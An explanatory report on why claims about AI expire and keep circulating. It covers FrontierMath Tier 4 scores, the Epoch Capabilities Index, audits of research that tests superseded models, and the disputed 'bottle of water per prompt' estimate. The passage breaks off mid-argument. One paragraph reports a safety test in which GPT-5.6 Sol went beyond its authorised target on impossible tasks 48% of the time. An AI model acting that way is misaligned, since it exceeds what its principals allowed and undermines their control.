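# How outdated claims about AI systems keep circulating and shape public opinion

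## What a stale claim is and how quickly claims about AI expire

Statements about what AI systems can do, what they cost and which rules govern them often stop being true within months, yet people go on quoting them. One example involves FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original problems that expert mathematicians wrote to test AI models. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists mostly of problems that professors and postdoctoral researchers each developed from a few weeks of work in their own field. When the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 on 11 July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no earlier AI had solved. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports this history in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch once wrote on its page of sample problems that AI might not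 solve some of them for decades.

GPT-5 Pro, which OpenAI released in October 2025, solved 13% of the problems in the runs behind Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Two models from the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 83.0% and 90.2%. The claim that the best AI solves one Tier 4 problem in twenty was therefore right in July 2025, but the true figure was more than twice as high that October and more than seven times as high the following March. The 97.6% record was also beaten on 29 September, when a run by Epoch put another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at the top of the table in LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* with 100%.

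A stale claim is one that was true, or fairly supported, when someone first made it and is now false or misleading, but that people still repeat as if it were current. For example, "AI can solve only 5% of research-level maths problems" was stale by autumn 2025, while "In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of Tier 4" will never go stale, because it includes the date.

### What a capability claim leaves unsaid

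A complete claim about what AI can do includes a system, the settings in which someone tested it, a task and a date. The date is the most obvious part to drop out, but other parts do too.

The system matters because benchmarks test specific models, not AI in general. In the week after the launch, Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 6.3% on Tier 4, while Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 scored zero. All four were well-known models at the time.

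Test settings are harder to see, and they can change a score a lot. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a test that lets a model reason and run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time. The model must submit an answer once it has used 660,000 tokens (the chunks of text that models process), and the answer earns one point or none. Another tester could choose other limits. On ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning test, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9%. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reported the lower figure for the benchmark's standard harness, the software that feeds tasks to a model and collects its answers. The model came close to a perfect score only when it ran with a custom adapter. Both numbers are correct, but a headline that gives only one of them misleads some readers.

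The task can also change while its name stays the same. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7, so the 5% and the 97.6% come from slightly different sets of problems. (The launch score is reported as "about 5%", 6.25% and 6.3%; solving three of the 48 problems that Epoch kept private gives 6.25%.) The corrections cannot explain the whole rise. Even if the early models had wrongly lost a point on each of the 19 faulty problems, the launch score would have been 22 out of 48, or 46%.

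AI systems can also perform very differently on similar tasks. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* tested five AIs on 68 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection that were still open in August 2026. Each AI had a budget of $300 per problem and had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. GPT-6 Astra, which had just saturated Tier 4, scored 3%, a result that will also become outdated.

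Claims about AI's resource use also leave out which systems they describe. For example, the popular claim that a single chatbot prompt uses a bottle of water rests on estimates for older systems.

### Five cases that people confuse

A claim about AI can be wrong today because it is outdated or for some other reason, and how to correct it depends on the reason.

Some claims about AI systems were false from the start rather than becoming false over time. For example, if the official answer to a FrontierMath problem was wrong, a report that a model had failed that problem was already wrong when it was published. Only a correction can fix such a report.

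Others were overtaken by events, like the 5% on Tier 4. Nobody made a mistake in July 2025; newer models arrived.

A claim can also be broader than the test behind it. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, describe an invented but realistic case. Researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, on clinical diagnosis with no reasoning mode, tools or web search. They conclude in their abstract that language models fail at diagnosis, and a news story then reports that AI does. This is a class-level claim, a conclusion about AI in general drawn from one or a few particular models. *Frontier Lag* estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in the field make such claims. A class-level claim may be wrong when it is published, if a better model was already available. It also goes out of date faster than the narrow finding, because one strong new model can make it false, while the narrow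 finding stays true of GPT-4o mini.

An old claim can pass for a new one when it uses words like "current" or "right now", because later readers can take them to refer to their own time. The conclusion of Epoch AI's November 2024 introduction to FrontierMath still contains the phrase "current models solve less than 2% of problems". Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills* told readers that "right now" AI models lack research-level mathematical reasoning. Both claims were fair when they appeared, but by March 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro was solving half of the problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3.

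The last kind of stale claim is a forecast whose date has passed. On the prediction site Manifold, where users bet play money, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* asked for the top score on 31 December 2025. A copy still online shows a 50% chance of a result between 10% and 20%, as though the question were open. A similar Manifold market for the end of 2026, *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, at one point showed a 4% chance of a score of 90% or more. Two models had scored that high by September, so the forecast was out of date before the year ended.

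A claim that was false from the start is not stale, and a widened claim is stale only if it was once fair. The other three kinds are stale as soon as someone repeats them as current.

The FrontierMath examples mostly make AI look weaker than it is, but stale claims can also make it look better than it is. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra includes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the public product, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. Quoting the 48% now about "OpenAI's models" makes the newer system look more dangerous than the test showed. If someone instead applies the 0% to GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model with a similar name, they make AI look safer than that test can support.

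### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark lasts long enough to show how quickly capability claims expire in general. Epoch AI found that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the top models all score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. The group therefore built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model.

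Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the statistics come partly from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. The calculation jointly estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope. A model whose capability is far below a benchmark's difficulty should score near 0%, and one whose capability is far above it should score near 100%. The slope determines how steeply the score rises in between. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an index score.

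Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The scale has no maximum, and only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

Epoch AI calculated that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The best score among models without a reasoning mode had risen by 6 points a year. At the faster pace, the best system tested eighteen months ago would be about 21 points behind today's best, nearly the gap between GPT-4 (126) and GPT-5.

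The same data show how quickly a "best model" claim expires. Thirteen models held the top score between 12 September 2024 and 9 June 2026, each for about 53 days on average. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra at the start of September as the world's most intelligent model, and it did top the index. *The Epoch Brief* reported that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174 against Astra's 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The trend line, based on record-holders up to June, predicted about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval from roughly 164 to 174, so the new record is at the top of that range. This is only one data point, but it gives no reason to expect claims to start lasting longer.

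An index score can also mislead if someone quotes it carelessly. GPT-5.5 Pro scores about 162. GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI released twelve days later, scores about 144, roughly the level of the best models in early 2025. Two people could each try "GPT-5.5" and form honest impressions of models more than a year of progress apart. Scores also change after publication. Lee gave Astra 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, three points below the later figure. Epoch recalculates the index as new results come in, and when it changed its statistical method in November, the stronger models' scores shifted by about a point on average.

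A more serious limit is that the index covers only what benchmarks test. Developers can tune models to well-known benchmarks, and Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose correctness is harder to check. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of the index. So "AI cannot do this job" may well stay true for longer than "AI cannot pass this test", and the index's rate of 14 points a year is a poor guide to how much longer.

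### How many quoted claims are stale

The damage depends on how fast claims expire and how old they are when people quote them. A small model combines these two factors using made-up inputs, so its results are only illustrative.

Suppose that every claim about AI expires at the same constant rate, r per month, whatever its age. A claim of age a is then still good with probability e^(−ra). Suppose also that the ages of quoted claims follow an exponential distribution with mean A, so that fresh claims are the most common and very old ones are rare. Averaged over all those ages, the probability that a quoted claim is still good comes to 1/(1 + rA). The rest are stale:

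expected stale share = rA / (1 + rA)

If claims have a half-life of 12 months, the expiry rate r is ln 2 / 12 = 0.0578 a month. If the average age A of quoted claims is 18 months, rA is 1.04 and 51% of them are stale. Halving the average age to 9 months lowers the stale share only to 34%, and lowering it to 20% would require an average age of a little over four months. Because the share depends only on the product of r and A, doubling the expiry rate raises it as much as doubling the average age. "Best model" claims have a mean life of 53 days, so an average age of 9 months would leave 84% of quotations stale.

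The assumptions leave out several things. Claims expire at different rates, which affects the result. If half of them never expired and the other half expired twice as fast, the average rate would be the same, but the stale share at 18 months would drop from 51% to 34%. Expiry also comes in bursts, since one strong release can make hundreds of claims outdated in a day. The ages of quoted claims don't follow a smooth curve either, because an old article that starts circulating again adds many quotations of the same age. People may also drop claims they know are outdated, which would lower the stale share, or prefer striking claims, which could raise or lower it.

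The formula also treats a claim as either accurate or stale, when many are somewhat inaccurate. And it wrongly treats a quotation that gives its own date as able to expire.

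## Research that tests superseded models

The formula for the stale share assumes that a claim is up to date when it first appears. Many academic findings about AI break that assumption because the model studied is already old when the paper comes out. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) examined 1,845 articles, preprints and conference papers from 2023 to 2026 that evaluate language models. The newest model in each had a median age of 474 days, nearly 16 months, at publication. Gabashvili identified a later model from the same developer for 1,809 of these publications, and 91% of those came out after the later model did. Among those published in 2026, the share was 97%.

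A result about an older model remains true of that model, but it misleads people who read it as information about AI today. Each step between the experiment and the reader makes that mistake easier.

### From the choice of model to the later citation

Researchers often test old or small models, and price is one likely reason. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, a top reasoning model running at high effort can cost 10 to 100 times as much per token as a smaller model from the same company.

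Gabashvili found usable submission dates for 545 journal articles. The newest model in each had a median age of 299 days when the journal received the manuscript. Those ten months cover everything before submission, including late adoption of the model, the experiment, the writing and any earlier rejections. It isn't possible to tell from the dates alone how much each of these contributed.

The delay before submission is longer than the delay from peer review and production, which adds a median of 137 days and usually gets the blame. Of the articles published after the tested model's successor was released, 80.6% were submitted when the successor was already out. Instant peer review would have let at most a fifth of them appear before the successor.

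Papers vary widely in how old their models are at publication. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, includes a journal article on Persian medical exams, published on 3 December 2025 from tests run that September. By then GPT-5, the newest model it tested, was about 118 days old, and GPT-5.1 was already out. This was still quick compared with a journal article on AI tutoring from later that month, which used a version of GPT-4o mini that was about 519 days old. A preprint on finance exams, also from that December, included a model only 21 days old.

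The abstract then leaves out most of the test's settings. Gringras and Salahshoor found 1,044 papers on models that have a reasoning mode, and only 23 of their abstracts (2.2%) state whether it was on. A journalist who works from the abstract cannot pass on a missing detail, and the headline is then likely to be about "AI", as in the GPT-4o mini example. This last step is plausible but unmeasured, since the example is a composite and Gringras and Salahshoor did not trace any real finding through the press.

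Papers fall further behind between publication and citation. By one estimate, the median paper is about 15 points behind the best available model on the Epoch Capabilities Index on the day it is published. Between March 2023 and April 2026, the best score rose by about 12.5 points a year. At that pace, if someone cites the paper a year later as evidence of what AI can do, they are describing a model about 27 points behind, which is more than the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

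### The Frontier Lag audit

Gringras and Salahshoor set out to measure how far the literature lags behind in capability, rather than in days. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, and found 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "large language model", "ChatGPT" or "Claude". They then used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts, and kept 18,574 papers that test a named model on a practical task. They had chosen five fields in advance (medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning) and grouped the rest together. They could get the full text of only 4,766 papers.

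For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor subtracted the index score of the strongest model tested from that of the best model available to the public on the day of the test. If the strongest model tested was GPT-3.5 Turbo and the best available was GPT-4, for example, the gap is 12.63 points. Most papers do not give the test date, so the researchers assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later.

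Among the 12,668 papers for which a gap could be calculated, the median gap between the model tested and the best model of its day was 10.45 points, slightly less than the roughly 12 points between successive major generations of a model family. About one paper in six tested the best model and had a gap of zero. The median was 3.09 points in scientific reasoning and 12.63 in education. It was 2.91 for preprints and 12.63 for journal articles.

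The gap grew by 4.07 points a year. The best score rose about three times as fast, so researchers were moving to better models, but at only about two-thirds of the speed needed to keep up. The growth was uneven. The median gap was 12.63 points for papers from 2023, 2.21 for those from 2024 and 14.01 for those from 2025 and early 2026. The dip is probably because GPT-4, the most common model in the 2024 papers, was still fairly close to the top when researchers tested it. Someone doing this audit at the end of 2024 might well have concluded that the problem was going away.

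### Older models, weaker siblings and missing settings

Gringras and Salahshoor separate three things that can put a paper behind the frontier.

Even in 2025, the strongest model tested in 810 of 8,775 papers was GPT-3.5 or older, by one audit's count.

AI companies often release a strong and a cheaper version of a model close together, and a paper may also test the cheaper one when the strong one is already out. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus came out on the same day, so a measure based on dates would treat them as equally current, although Opus scores higher. In 4,014 papers, the tested model had a stronger version released within 90 days of it, and the median difference in score was 12.63 points.

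This median difference is the least reliable number in the audit. It covers only papers that tested a model with a stronger sibling, so the difference has to be positive. Also, 2,588 of the 4,014 papers involve the same pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023 and GPT-4 from March 2023, which are exactly 90 days apart in the data. OpenAI dates GPT-4's release one day earlier. With that date, the pair is 91 days apart and misses the cut-off, and the median falls to 8.54. On another capability scale, the Artificial Analysis index, the median is zero.

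The remaining component is the settings that a paper does not report. Of the 524 papers on reasoning models whose full text was available, 21.2% state whether reasoning was on. Across all the full texts, 18.4% give the date of the test. Most papers (71.9%) describe their prompts, but only 5.6% of those on models that can use tools say whether the model had access to any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) report every setting that applies to their model. The unreported settings may have been adequate, but readers cannot check.

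Small handicaps can add up to a large one. Suppose that a test differs from the best possible one in nine settings, and that each setting on its own preserves 95% of what the model can do. If the effects are independent, they multiply:

0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63

If each of nine test settings preserves 95% of a model's capability, about 63% is left (0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63). If each preserves 90%, about 39% is left. Each choice looks minor to the person making it, but in the second case the test misses more than half of what the model can do.

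The settings aren't really independent, though. More reasoning time can partly make up for missing tools or weaker scaffolding, the software that lets a model work through a task in steps. Gringras and Salahshoor also applied the exercise to SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. In their example, nine downgrades lower Claude Opus 4.6's score from 80.8% to 9.9%. But only three of the nine are based on results from that benchmark, and each of those also replaces the model with an older one. The other six are estimates from related experiments. The example shows how downgrades compound, but it does not measure how much capability a typical paper misses.

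There is a cruder count for actual papers. In fields where one would expect a comparison with human professionals, 8.9% of papers test a model at least 12 points behind, have minimal or missing settings, and draw a conclusion about AI in general without any human comparison. The share is 36.8% if either the general conclusion or the missing comparison is enough to meet the last criterion.

Papers often draw conclusions about AI in general, whichever model they tested. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts make claims about AI as a whole, based on the language model's labels and a correction from 231 papers that two people had coded. Treating one coder's labels as the standard gives 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the coder. The odds that an abstract makes such a claim rose by about 23% with each year of publication, while the differences between models and modes were also growing.

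### What the audit leaves open

The headline gap depends heavily on when the tests took place. For the 746 papers that state their test date and have a usable score, the median gap is only 3.52 points. Researchers who record the date may also be more careful to use a current model, or the 180 days assumed for the other papers may be too short. If the tests in the other papers took place a full year before publication, the overall median drops to 3.83, and if they took place on the day of publication, it rises to 14.84. The gap is positive under every assumption, but its size of about 10 points is much less certain.

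Papers that mention ChatGPT without a version cause a similar problem. The audit found 2,659 of them and counts each mention as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Matching each mention to the date of the test instead gives a median gap of 9.01 for the whole audit. If all of these papers used the best OpenAI model in ChatGPT at the time, including paid versions, the median falls to 2.21. That assumption is surely too generous. Among 75 papers whose full text names the model, and whose tests came after GPT-4o's release, 46 used something older than GPT-4o. The true median still depends on information that thousands of authors left out.

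A language model also did the coding, and the two human coders checked a sample. They agreed fairly well on whether an abstract was about AI in general, but less on which model was a paper's main one, with a score of 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gringras and Salahshoor had committed in advance to pause and revalidate if that score fell below 0.80, but did not. They replaced the coders' judgement with a fixed rule that picks the highest-scoring model in each paper. This rule favours the papers because it usually gives the smallest gap available.

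The audit's biggest limit, which its researchers stress, is that it measured how far the tested models were from the frontier, not whether the findings were wrong. They reran none of the experiments, so nobody knows how many results would change with a newer model. If old models were the reason for gloomy findings, papers with negative conclusions should use weaker models than papers with positive ones. The pooled data showed no sign of this, with a difference of −0.29 points and a confidence interval from −0.79 to 0.20. The labels for positive and negative conclusions were among the less reliable ones, and authors may judge an old model by lower standards. Still, the audit does not support the claim that outdated testing makes AI research more pessimistic overall.

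### Medical research

Medicine has the most studies of this kind, and they generally find a large lag. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) examined 11,628 records from January 2023 to June 2026 in PubMed, the main index of medical literature. For each record, they measured the time between the release of the newest model named and the record's publication. The mean rose from about four months (1.33 quarters) to about eighteen (6.08 quarters) over that period.

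Part of this increase is automatic, because the lag would grow by three months every three months if researchers never changed models and developers never updated the old ones. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimated that the mean lag would have reached 10.92 quarters if the mix of model families had stayed as it was in 2023, and that moving to newer models had offset 56% of the expected drift. This resembles the two-thirds in Frontier Lag, although that study measures capability rather than time and covers a different set of papers.

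Randomised trials, which doctors trust most, tested the oldest models. The median trial tested a model that was 21 months old, against three months for the median preprint. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this to the choice of model rather than the slowness of trials. Among studies of model families that still received updates, trials lagged no more than other designs. But 62% of trials tested a family whose developer had stopped releasing new versions, compared with 16% of preprints.

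I would not lean on that explanation too hard, and neither should a journal editor.

A model family counts as discontinued if its last release came before 2024. A trial that began with GPT-3.5 in early 2023, when the model was current, and reported in 2025 would count as a trial of a discontinued family, so slow research can look like a poor choice of model. The comparison among current families rests on only 22 trials, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues accept that it does not rule out an effect of slow research.

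They also found that only half of the randomised trials specify the model version, against 83% of studies that compare models. They searched only titles and abstracts, so their conclusion that half of the randomised evidence cannot be tied to a definite system goes too far. Ko, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, checked 159 papers from the top tenth of medical journals against a reporting checklist, and 96.9% of them gave the model version. So the version is often in the article but not in the abstract, the part that most people read. Even in these journals, only 50.9% of papers reported the date of the queries, 49.1% the exact prompt and 6.3% whether the model had web access.

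Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, examined what the studies test, not how old the models are. They identified 4,609 peer-reviewed clinical studies from January 2022 to September 2025, of which only 19 were prospective randomised trials. About two-thirds of the models in these studies came from OpenAI. Because so much of the evidence is about one company's products, a single release by that company can make a large part of the literature out of date.

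### Are older models the ones people use?

The main defense of testing superseded models is that a study doesn't need to test the best model to be useful. Many people use a chatbot's free tier, and a hospital may keep the same system for years. A study of a cheap or older model may be more relevant to them than a study of a model they will never use.

Gringras and Salahshoor planned to measure how far research lags behind the systems people use by comparing the models tested in each paper with the best affordable model, meaning one that cost at most ten times as much as the cheapest basic model on the same date. They never ran the comparison, because it needs the price of every model on every date since 2022, and the size of the lag is still unknown.

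A dispute between Google and the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact shows how hard it is even to identify those systems. In February 2026 Full Fact began asking several chatbots about false claims just before it published its own articles on them, and again afterwards. In five months it found 39 major errors. Several models, for example, mistook an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair window for a real photograph. Full Fact does not state how many questions it asked, so the errors do not give an error rate.

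Google replied that Full Fact had "accessed out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel" that most people do not use. OpenAI also objected to the developer channel, and said the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. Full Fact said outsiders cannot tell which version runs in the apps, so it had sampled Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro.

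Full Fact's published list shows how much of the result Google's answer could explain. The list has 33 entries from before the fact checks appeared, and 21 involve a Gemini model. In 14 of those, only the 2.5 models went wrong. The other seven include Gemini 3.1 Pro, then part of Google's newest generation. Old models may therefore account for up to two-thirds of the Gemini entries, but not the rest, and Google's answer does not apply to the 12 entries about only Grok and ChatGPT.

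Google also said that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact checks were already online, and Full Fact had seen several models correct themselves by citing those articles. The retest therefore cannot show whether the website uses a better model or simply found the fact checks.

Google is right that a test through a developer channel may not match what the public sees. But Full Fact could not tell which versions people were using in the apps, and anyone still using one of the older models gets its mistakes. The reply about cheap models therefore justifies testing them, as long as the researchers say who uses the model and when. It does not justify presenting the findings as a conclusion about "AI chatbots" in general, as Full Fact did.

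### The VERSIO-AI checklist

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist of 13 items, called VERSIO-AI, for any paper that reports what a model can do. Authors would identify the exact model, how they accessed it and the test dates. They would explain why they chose that version over others in the same family and describe any comparison with humans or anything else. They would also report the reasoning mode and effort, tools, scaffolding, prompts, sampling settings and number of runs. The last item is whether the conclusion matches the evidence.

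A journal would reject a paper without review if it lacked any of three core items: the exact model name, the reasoning mode if the model has one, and the "capability frame", which is whether the paper is about the best AI available, an affordable system in use or one particular tier. Researchers could then not present a study of a small, cheap model as a study of the frontier. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the core items would take about two sentences in most papers.

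This core does not include the test date. A separate specification of the same checklist requires both the model version and the test date, and Gringras and Salahshoor have not yet reconciled the two. The second rule is better for preventing stale claims, because a reader can look up when a company released a model, but only the authors know when they tested it.

It is unclear whether journals would enforce either rule. Under CONSORT-AI, a guideline for clinical trials of AI, researchers are already supposed to report the version of the algorithm, but compliance has been patchy. A checklist also can't show whether the prompts were any good, only whether researchers described them. And because it applies only to the paper, a reporter can still turn a precise abstract into a headline about AI in general.

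Better reporting would not make the tested models newer. Gringras and Salahshoor want funders to pay for access to frontier models, but they have not estimated how much that would narrow the gap. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that researchers commit to the newest model available when they register a trial, or treat the model as a part they can replace during the study. Gabashvili suggests publishing data and methods before peer review is complete.

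Even when a paper describes the model it tested perfectly, it may be impossible to repeat the test. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the 15 models it names were no longer available when checked on 17 August 2026. Readers of such a paper can know exactly which system it describes, but they can't find out whether the result holds for the system that replaced it unless someone runs a new experiment.

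## The claim that one prompt uses a bottle of water

People sometimes repeat figures about what AI consumes without giving the model or date, as they do with test results. The most familiar is the claim that a single chatbot prompt uses a bottle of water. Shaolei Ren, an engineering professor at the University of California, Riverside, made the calculations behind it, but he no longer accepts it as a description of today's chatbots. Magazines and websites were still repeating it in 2026.

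### Two estimates, one bottle

The bottle comparison dates from April 2023. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-3 model used 500 ml of water for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length responses, depending on where and when it ran. Ren, the paper's corresponding author, gave a slightly different range in Syed's *The Secret Water Footprint of AI Technology*, saying that ChatGPT needed a bottle for a short conversation of 20 to 50 questions and answers.

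In March 2024, Forbes compared the water used by a single ChatGPT conversation to a standard plastic bottle, as Smithsonian Magazine later recounted. *The Real Water Cost of Artificial Intelligence*, a poster from the Indiana Geological and Water Survey at Indiana University, makes the same comparison without mentioning how long the conversation is. Someone who hears only "a conversation" will probably picture three or four exchanges rather than fifty.

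On 18 September 2024 The Washington Post published a new calculation by Ren for GPT-4. Ren estimated that generating one 100-word email uses 519 ml of water, assuming an average American data centre. That is about thirty times the 2023 estimate for one GPT-3 response, but because 519 ml is about one bottle, both estimates became associated with a bottle of water.

Other outlets picked up the new figure within days. Crouse (2024), in *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle*, named the 2023 preprint as the basis of the Post's reporting, although the preprint has no figure for GPT-4. Fortune ran the story on 23 September and again the following January, under a new headline about the California wildfires. Thier (2025), in *California wildfires raise alarm on water-guzzling AI like ChatGPT*, calculated that one email a week would use 27 litres a year, and that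 if one in ten US residents, "16 million people", did the same, they would use more than 435 million litres. The retelling also introduced an error, since a tenth of US residents is about 34 million people.

*I might have found the specific way*, by the independent researcher Andy Masley, lists many more outlets that repeated the claim. Tom's Hardware and Futurism did so in September 2024, Engineering & Technology magazine in November, and the fact-checking site Snopes in January 2025. Newsweek and Katie Couric Media were still repeating it in February 2026.

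Late that May, Ren told Masley by email that the estimate was out of date. Three weeks later the website Space Daily published *We tend to think of AI as a software problem* (2026), whose headline says that writing a 100-word email with ChatGPT uses roughly a bottle of water. On 1 July Space Daily's *AI feels weightless, but it's thirsty* (2026) gave a bottle for 10 to 50 GPT-3 replies. These two figures for a short piece of text, published within a fortnight, differ by a factor of ten to fifty. In September a research paper, *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026), repeated the older GPT-3 figure for "medium-length AI responses" without naming the model.

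### The arithmetic

A data centre uses water in two main ways. Many sites evaporate water to get rid of the heat from their servers. The power plants that supply the electricity also evaporate water, usually somewhere else. Both amounts grow in proportion to the energy a prompt uses:

water per prompt = energy per prompt × (cooling water per kWh + power-plant water per kWh)

For an average US site, Li and colleagues used 0.55 litres of water per kWh for cooling and 3.14 for power plants, a total of 3.69. They assumed a GPT-3 response takes 4 watt-hours (Wh), based on a statement by GPT-3's developers that 100 pages of text take about 0.4 kWh. The Post's figure for GPT-4 was based on an assumed 140 Wh per email.

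GPT-3: 0.004 kWh × 3.69 = 0.0148 litres, or about 15 ml

GPT-4: 0.140 kWh × 3.69 = 0.517 litres, or about 517 ml

The second result is within 2 ml of the Post's 519. The paper's own total for GPT-3 is a little higher, at 16.9 ml, because a data centre draws about 1.17 kWh for every kWh that reaches its servers, and generating the extra electricity also uses water. The same adjustment would raise the result for 140 Wh to 592 ml, so the Post's figure seems either to leave out this overhead or to include it already in the 140 Wh.

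At 16.9 ml per response, a bottle covers about 30 responses. The range of 10 to 50 responses comes mostly from differences between places. The paper's highest figure is 47.5 ml, for Washington state, and its lowest is 7.1 ml, for Ireland, where a bottle would cover 70 responses.

About 85% of the bottle in the GPT-4 calculation is power-plant water, and the data centre uses the other 77 ml. Masley says many people who saw the Post's graphic thought the whole bottle went into cooling the servers, and he also objects to how researchers count the power-plant water. Roughly half of that water in the US average evaporates from lakes and rivers behind hydroelectric dams, and would whether or not a data centre bought the electricity. Without this evaporation, the figure for Washington state drops from 47.5 ml to about 5.5 ml.

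Researchers disagree about whether to count power-plant water. Jonathan Koomey, a researcher on computing and energy, told Undark (2025) that it probably shouldn't be part of a data centre's footprint, because other industries don't usually count theirs. Li and colleagues consider it part of the true footprint and want companies to report it as standard practice. A figure that leaves it out isn't wrong, but it isn't comparable with one that includes it.

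### Newer estimates

In 2025 Google estimated that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps uses 0.24 Wh of electricity and 0.26 ml of water, about five drops (Masley, *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*). *Expert Assessment* (2025) points out that the 0.26 ml covers only cooling water on site. Including the water used by power plants, at 3.14 litres per kWh, adds another 0.75 ml and brings the total to about 1 ml.

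Ren told The Verge that Google was "hiding the critical information". The objection was still news in November 2026, when Mukherjee (2026) reported in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* that researchers put the real figure far higher once they count power plants. By this report's arithmetic, it is about four times higher, so 500 median prompts would still use only one bottle of water. The "five drops" figure can also mislead, and it will become outdated. It describes the median text prompt in one company's apps in 2025, so half of those prompts used more.

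The other figures from 2025 are less complete. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that an average ChatGPT query uses "roughly one fifteenth of a teaspoon" of water, or about a third of a millilitre. Undark noted that Altman didn't define an average query or explain whether the figure included training. Epoch AI estimated energy use but not water use. According to Masley, even its figure for the longest input it considered was less than a third of the 140 Wh used in the bottle claim.

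Ren's own estimate for an average chatbot prompt is now about 15 ml of water, including water used at power plants. About 5 ml of that is used in the data centre.

| Estimate | Energy | Cooling water | Power-plant water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 response (Li and colleagues) | 4 Wh | 2.2 ml | 12.6 ml | 15 ml |
| GPT-4 email (The Washington Post, 2024) | 140 Wh | 77 ml | 440 ml | 517 ml |
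| Median Gemini text prompt (Google, 2025) | 0.24 Wh | 0.26 ml | 0.75 ml | 1 ml |
| Average chatbot prompt (Ren, 2026) | about 4 Wh, implied | 5 ml | 10 ml | 15 ml |

The first two rows use the simple formula, without the 1.17 overhead. The energy in the last row is the 15 ml total divided by 3.69 litres per kWh.

Ren's current figure is still fifteen times the total that follows from Google's data. Part of the difference may come from comparing an average with a median, since a few very long prompts can raise an average a lot. Google also runs its own chips and data centres, which may be more efficient than most. A fair range for an ordinary chatbot prompt is therefore something like 1 to 15 ml, with the upper figure coming from Ren, who also calculated the bottle estimate.

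### Outdated, or wrong from the start?

Ren and Masley agree that a bottle of water per prompt is wrong for chatbots in 2026, but they disagree about whether it was a reasonable estimate in 2024. If it was, the claim is outdated, and stating the date and model it refers to would mostly fix it. If it wasn't, the original estimate needs a correction.

Ren considers his estimate outdated. He told Masley that it was "time-specific, assumption-based" and should not be used to describe ChatGPT in general or today's optimised systems. In an interview that Nautilus republished, he attributed the change to more efficient models. Masley acknowledges in Bateman and Masley (2026), *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?*, that Ren thought the estimate reasonable when he made it.

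Masley thinks the figure was 50 to 250 times too high from the start. Ren never published his method for the 140 Wh estimate, so Masley tried to reconstruct it. In a podcast, Ren said that he interpolated from smaller models, and that writing two emails with GPT-4 would take as much energy as driving a Tesla Model 3 for a mile. That works out to about 137 Wh per email.

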